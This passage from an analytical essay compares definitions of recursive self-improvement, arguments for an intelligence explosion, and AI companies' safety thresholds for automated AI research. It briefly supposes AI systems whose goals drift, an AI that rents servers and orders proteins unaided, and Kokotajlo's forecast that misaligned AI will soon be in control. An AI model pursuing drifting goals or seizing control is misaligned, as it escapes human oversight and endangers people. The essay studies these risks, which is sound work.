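The word means "unaided" in the first line and "confined" in the second. The AI in Yudkowsky's scenario redesigns itself "without outside help", but it also rents servers and orders custom proteins from laboratories, so it is unaided but not confined. The same confusion can also make an explosion seem more likely. A company that has removed people from its research loop might conclude that its progress no longer depends on anything outside the company, although it still has to buy chips and electricity.

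"Stable" also has two senses. Yudkowsky writes of an AI with stable preferences, meaning that it keeps its goals as it changes. In the mathematics of growth, a process is stable if small disturbances die away, so a self-improving system is stable if a small gain fades and unstable if that gain leads to larger and larger ones.

"Stable" can describe an AI's goals or its growth, and neither kind of stability implies the other. If the gains from self-improvement level off, growth is stable, but the AI's goals may still have drifted, so the leveling off is not evidence that a successor will be safe. An AI could also keep its goals intact throughout an intelligence explosion, when its growth is unstable. Chalmers uses "unstable" in a third sense, to describe the strategy of relying on AI systems without goals of their own, because someone will probably build systems with goals eventually.

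### The arguments compared

| Argument | Closure | Stability | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Supposes that AI can improve a lot with computers it has or can rent | Sets goals aside as a separate, unsolved problem | Argues from evolution and the room above human minds |
| Chalmers | Treats a shortage of resources as a defeater | Treats unwillingness as the likeliest defeater, and expects AIs to pass on their values | States it as the proportionality thesis |
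| Bostrom | Allows for outside researchers, but leaves out factories and power | Argues about goals separately | Assumes that recalcitrance falls |
| Patel | Argues that AI will soon match the best AI researchers | Has no step about goals | Expects many years of progress in one |
| Thorstad | Grants human-level AI, but doubts that factories and energy supply can speed up enough | Does not rely on it | Doubts that rapid growth would last |
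| Chollet | Denies that a mind can improve much apart from its surroundings | Has no step about goals | Expects linear progress |
| Bringsjord | Considers what a machine can reach by rewriting itself | Has no step about goals | Denies a kind of gain that practical improvement does not need |

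## How the disagreement is framed

Under Bringsjord's definition, self-improvement is impossible no matter what AI systems do. Current definitions are less extreme, but whether recursive self-improvement has already started still depends on which one is used. Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects the terms that 28 publications, starting with Good's paper, have used for the process and its results. Most of the terms never caught on beyond the publication that introduced them, and some of the more widely used ones have several meanings. The writer Vernor Vinge used "singularity" for a point at which our old models of the world stop applying. The economist William Nordhaus defined it as economic growth of more than 20% a year, and other economists use the word for growth that becomes infinite in a finite time.

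### One company under six definitions

Some definitions of recursive self-improvement depend on how much people still do. Lee and Thompson (2026), in *The five most important debates in AI right now*, describe it as a threshold beyond which AI can improve itself "without human intervention". They list four conditions that would have to hold for it to be near. AI would have to write better code faster every few months, move from narrow tasks to open-ended ones, and take over more of engineers' work with no loss of quality. Researchers at the leading companies would also have to judge its work to be better than that of the best human coders, and outside evaluators would have to agree. All four conditions could hold while people still chose every research problem, so meeting them would suggest progress toward the threshold but wouldn't prove that AI had crossed it.

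Cotra proposed a more precise scale in April 2026, which Cunningham's collection includes. AI reaches *adequacy* in a field when it can just barely keep producing output without any people. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people, and *supremacy* when removing the people would speed progress up. Suppose a laboratory produces 100 units of research a year, but would produce 40 without its AI and 5 without its people. Its AI has reached adequacy but not parity. If the laboratory would instead produce 30 without its AI and 60 without its people, the AI has reached parity.

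For research, the closure premise requires only adequacy, so it could hold in a laboratory that would lose 95% of its output without its human staff. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. This milestone is close to parity, since it is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.

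Other definitions depend on speed. Clark separates a "maximalist" version of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system can autonomously design its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies get a compounding boost to their productivity. A third group requires self-sustaining growth. Some of these definitions hold the supply of chips fixed, as in the "software-only singularity", while others also count the slower loop in which revenue pays for new chips. A company's growth could therefore count as self-sustaining when that loop is included but not when the chip supply is held fixed.

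Two further definitions depend on what the AI changes. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, argues that Yudkowsky used the term in 2008 to mean a running AI rewriting the algorithm it thinks with, which is different from AI systems doing AI research. Chen and colleagues reserve "open-ended" recursive self-improvement for systems that also change the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed outside standard. If an AI designed all its successors by itself, but always to do better on the same human-made tests, Anthropic would count this as recursive self-improvement, while Chen and colleagues would call it "bounded self-refinement".

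Applied to Anthropic in late 2026, these definitions give different answers:

| Definition | What it requires | Does it apply? | Premise it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's broad usage | AI helps build a better AI, which helps build the next | Yes | None fully |
| Clark's prosaic version | AI gives the company a compounding speed-up | There is a speed-up, but it may not be compounding | Gains |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Progress accelerates with no growth in outside inputs | Probably not | Gains |
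| Clark's maximalist version | AI designs its successor by itself | No | Closure |
| Lermen's narrow sense | A running AI rewrites its own algorithm | No, the company trains separate successors | Closure, within one program |
| Chen and colleagues' open-ended version | AI also changes the standard of improvement | No | Closure, including the evaluator |

None of the six requires a successor to keep its predecessor's goals, so people can agree that recursive self-improvement has begun without having discussed whether goals stay stable.

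CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a research center at Georgetown University, describes how some observers see the start of Good's feedback loop in the same use of AI tools that others find fairly mundane. Confusion arises when a writer uses evidence that fits one definition to support a conclusion that depends on another. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, describes recursive self-improvement as autonomous, runaway acceleration and writes that we are in its "early-to-middle stages". The evidence is METR's finding that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed, which is acceleration but is not autonomous or, so far, runaway.

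Mowshowitz, who also discusses a November 2026 post by Dean Ball on the terminology, accepts that recursive self-improvement doesn't begin at a single moment. He still finds it useful to speak of a point when it has clearly begun in earnest. By then, people are increasingly out of the loop, progress is accelerating, and we should expect the acceleration to continue through what would once have been many years of progress. This is close to what most people fear, but the expectation of continued acceleration is a forecast, so two people who agreed on everything that had happened so far could still disagree about whether the point had passed.

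The definition would matter even more in a law. A ban on recursive self-improvement in the broad sense would cover an engineer who uses a coding assistant to speed up a training run, while a ban on the maximalist version would not yet affect anyone.

### What the "self" is

When a company uses one model to help build the next, it isn't obvious what has improved itself. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is and suggests that where we draw a system's boundaries affects how we understand what it can do.

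If the self is one running program, as in Lermen's sense, a model that trains a different model has not improved itself. If the self is a series of models, the company's staff and chips are outside help. If it is the whole company, the staff are part of the self, and the company was improving itself before it had any useful AI. If it is the whole economy, even the chip factories are part of the self. The more the self includes, the easier it is to call a process self-improvement, and the less the label indicates about what AI can do without people. The closure premise avoids this problem because it requires AI to do the work, however the self is defined.

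Lermen argues that some consequences, including those for stability, depend on whether an AI rewrites itself or automates research. For example, Salib's worry about creating a competitor applies mainly to an AI that trains a separate model.

Salvaggio's main doubt is about closed loops. Today's AI agents are usually many copies of one model, and Salvaggio thinks their work will converge without more varied input. This is an objection to AI that works without people only if such AI is also cut off from other outside input.

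But Salvaggio also describes a study that is harder to answer. In the summer of 2026, researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents could not see the papers, and the human researchers graded what they produced. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at nearly everything else, because they didn't take in feedback and kept going when an approach had obviously failed. They could run experiments, so being cut off from the world doesn't explain the result. Access to outside information helps only if a system changes its approach when the evidence calls for it. Salvaggio anticipates the reply that this is a weakness of existing models. That may be right, but the study still counts against the claim that closure has already happened.

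### Thresholds in company safety policies

AI companies have had to turn these ideas into rules because their safety policies specify what they will do when AI becomes good enough at AI research. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July contains the threshold for a doubled pace of progress. Cotra explains that, to meet it, Anthropic must observe or expect the doubling, and the cause must plausibly be AI automating research rather than faster growth in computing or other inputs.

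A company could cross this threshold while its human researchers remained essential, or have AI do all its research and still not cross it, if harder problems kept the pace at 1.5 times the old one. Whether a company has crossed also depends on the baseline. If its benchmark score rises by 18 points a year, it has doubled a baseline of 9 points but not one of 12. The words "expect" and "plausibly" make the threshold easier to cross early, which is sensible in a safety rule because conclusive evidence might come too late.

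OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, defines two capability levels. OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model with "Critical" capability requires safeguards even during development. In a separate document on its legal obligations, published in May, OpenAI (2026) described this framework as still the foundation of its approach.

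OpenAI's framework defines the Critical level of self-improvement as fully automated AI research, shown by either of two signs. The early sign is an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. The late sign is that developing a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this pace lasts for several months. The framework thus treats automation and speed as signs of the same thing, although either can occur without the other.

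*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, argues that the late sign would come too late, after about three years' worth of progress. That figure depends on the meaning of "several months", which the post criticizes OpenAI for not defining. At five times the old pace, three months would bring 15 months of progress, and seven months almost three years. The post adds that self-improvement was the only category in the GPT-5.5 safety report with no outside evaluators.

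The post proposes halting development when METR's time horizon passes two months, meaning that AI succeeds half the time on tasks that take people two months. One advantage is that an independent body could measure this before progress had sped up fivefold. But the time horizon measures AI performance on a set of test tasks, so a company's AI could pass two months while the company still depended on people for the rest of its research.

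Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its 2025 versions, set separate thresholds for speed and automation. One was for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress, and the other was for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Anthropic had a similar pair in March 2025, one for AI that could fully automate entry-level AI research and the other for a dramatic acceleration.

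| Threshold | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026: AI doubles the pace of progress | A speed-up, which is evidence about gains | Closure, and whether the gains will continue |
| OpenAI, late sign: five times the 2024 pace | A larger speed-up that has lasted | Closure, and how long it will go on |
| OpenAI, early sign: AI surpasses research scientists | Most of closure within research | Gains, and the supply of chips |
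| Google DeepMind, 2025: AI can replace any AI research team | Most of closure within research | Gains, and the supply of chips |
| Anthropic, 2025: AI automates entry-level research | A small part of closure | Senior research, and gains |

None of these thresholds measures whether a model's goals stay stable. A company may test its models' goals separately, but a model whose goals had drifted would be no closer to crossing any of the thresholds. The thresholds also don't measure whether growth can sustain itself, so a company that reports crossing one has not reported an intelligence explosion.

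### Who has to prove what

Thorstad places the burden of proof on people who expect an intelligence explosion, but other writers treat the feedback loop as the normal case. Cotra considers it a reasonable default that AI will speed up researchers more as it improves, and calculates that if this acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Both sides extrapolate from the past, but they assume different patterns will continue. Suppose AI progressed at its old pace in 2025 and at twice that pace in 2026. Someone who regards 2026 as a one-time jump predicts three years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, from 2027 to 2029. Someone who expects the new pace to last predicts six years' worth, and someone who expects the pace to double every year predicts 28 (4 + 8 + 16). One fast year isn't enough evidence to choose between these predictions.

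Skeptics who expect progress to continue at its present pace are also making a claim about the loop, though a weaker one, because by Cotra's reasoning AI has to help more and more just to hold the doubled pace.

When people say which premise they doubt, it is easier to see what would change their minds. One of Naam's points in September, according to Smith's summary, was that AI could automate only short pieces of research. That would be disproved if AI carried out long research projects unaided. Another was that improvements in AI capability should speed up research by less and less, which would be disproved if each new model sped up research by more than the one before.

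Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, does this accounting for the other side. Davidson separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence, and takes METR's report as strong evidence for the first and moderate evidence for the second. The second claim depends on a loop with three links:

1. *More capable AI supplies more research labor.* Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than before, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labor.
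2. *More labor means more total research effort.* Progress has roughly doubled in speed without running out of computing for experiments. Davidson takes this to rule out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but not a bottleneck that appears later.
3. *More effort produces more capable AI.* Some of the recent progress came from research being more productive than expected, for example through reinforcement learning.

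Davidson adds that anyone who accepts the acceleration has to raise their estimate of at least one link. Someone who doubts that AI caused it should conclude that research effort produces more progress than they thought. This is a fair challenge to skeptics, but the third link is the easiest to overestimate. A new training method can make research unusually productive for a year or two until the easy gains run out, in which case the past year is a poor guide to the returns on the next round of research.

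People who expect an explosion can also say in advance what would count against their view. Lifland and colleagues compare METR's figures with *AI 2027*, a scenario that several of them helped write, and find that AI's contribution to the pace of progress is about five months ahead of the scenario. Before the report, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now all of them expect one in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows progress down. If that forecast is clearly wrong, it would be evidence against their view of how soon closure will arrive, but weaker evidence about gains, because the loop might still be strong once AI did all the research.

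Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observes that the usual claims about recursive self-improvement, superintelligence and social transformation each combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about speed and scale. The evidence for the direction is now much better than the evidence for the speed. Skeptics would find it hard to defend the claim that AI is not taking over more and more of AI research, but enthusiasts need much more argument to get from that trend to a century of progress in a decade.

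### Where Erdil and Kokotajlo part

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo discussed the prospect of an intelligence explosion with Patel in late November 2026. Erdil put the chance of one before 2029 at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil thought they differed mainly in how much they believed in a software-only singularity. In that scenario, computing power stays fixed and the amount of real-world data stays roughly fixed. Better AI uses those resources so much more efficiently that the feedback continues for "many orders of magnitude" before it dies out, and brings something like ten years of progress in six months.

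This dispute is about the gains premise under fixed resources. Erdil considers the evidence too weak for high confidence in the scenario, but doesn't dismiss it. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. He thinks progress will then probably accelerate a lot, and he expects current weaknesses, such as AI needing far more data than people do, to "melt away" relatively quickly.

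The probabilities alone would not be enough to locate the disagreement. In a simplified model, the chance of an explosion is the chance that AI automates AI research in time, multiplied by the chance that this then leads to an explosion. The product can exceed 50% only if both chances do. A product of 15% could come from a 75% chance of automation and a 20% chance that an explosion follows, or from 25% and 60%. Erdil's doubt would be mostly about gains in the first case and mostly about closure in the second.

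Erdil's own explanation suggests that he and Kokotajlo disagree about gains. But Patel also reports that Erdil's median date for "full automation" is 2040. If that means automating AI research, the two also differ greatly about closure. If it means automating all human work, Erdil could expect automated AI research much sooner and still doubt that automation would quickly spread to other work. Their expectations for 2027 are consistent with either reading. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

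Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different and that either was high enough for the world to need a serious plan. Their practical advice differs more. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development. Kokotajlo expects that unless companies slow down substantially, AI systems with the wrong goals will probably be in control within a couple of years. His forecast requires both large gains and a failure of stability, because an intelligence explosion in which AI kept the goals people wanted would not lead to this result.

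### Whether an explosion is the right question

Smith now doubts that debates about AI safety should center on whether an explosion is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent one. AI's effects depend largely on what it can do, however it gained those abilities. An AI system that can break into a hospital's computers is dangerous even if people took ten years to build it and it never improves again. Lee and Thompson treat cyberattacks and job losses as separate debates from recursive self-improvement, and neither requires an explosion. People who prepare only for an explosion may neglect harms that are already possible, and they may relax too much if AI progress levels off.

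The speed of progress matters even if AI would eventually reach the same level. Suppose independent testers need three months to study a new model. If the company replaces its models once a year, their findings are useful for nine months. If it replaces them every two months, the testers finish their report after the model has gone out of use. Laws and international agreements usually take even longer to make.

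Speed also changes the balance of power between companies and between countries. If progress becomes ten times faster, a company six months ahead of its rivals has a lead that would have taken five years to build at the old pace, which could be a decisive advantage. This example requires only a constant speed-up, so the pace can matter even if Smith is right that an explosion is the wrong dividing line.

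Mowshowitz writes that no existing plan would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027, and concludes that people need more time. But he warns against plans that work only if the crucial events happen in 2027, since small changes in the rate of acceleration can change the date a lot.
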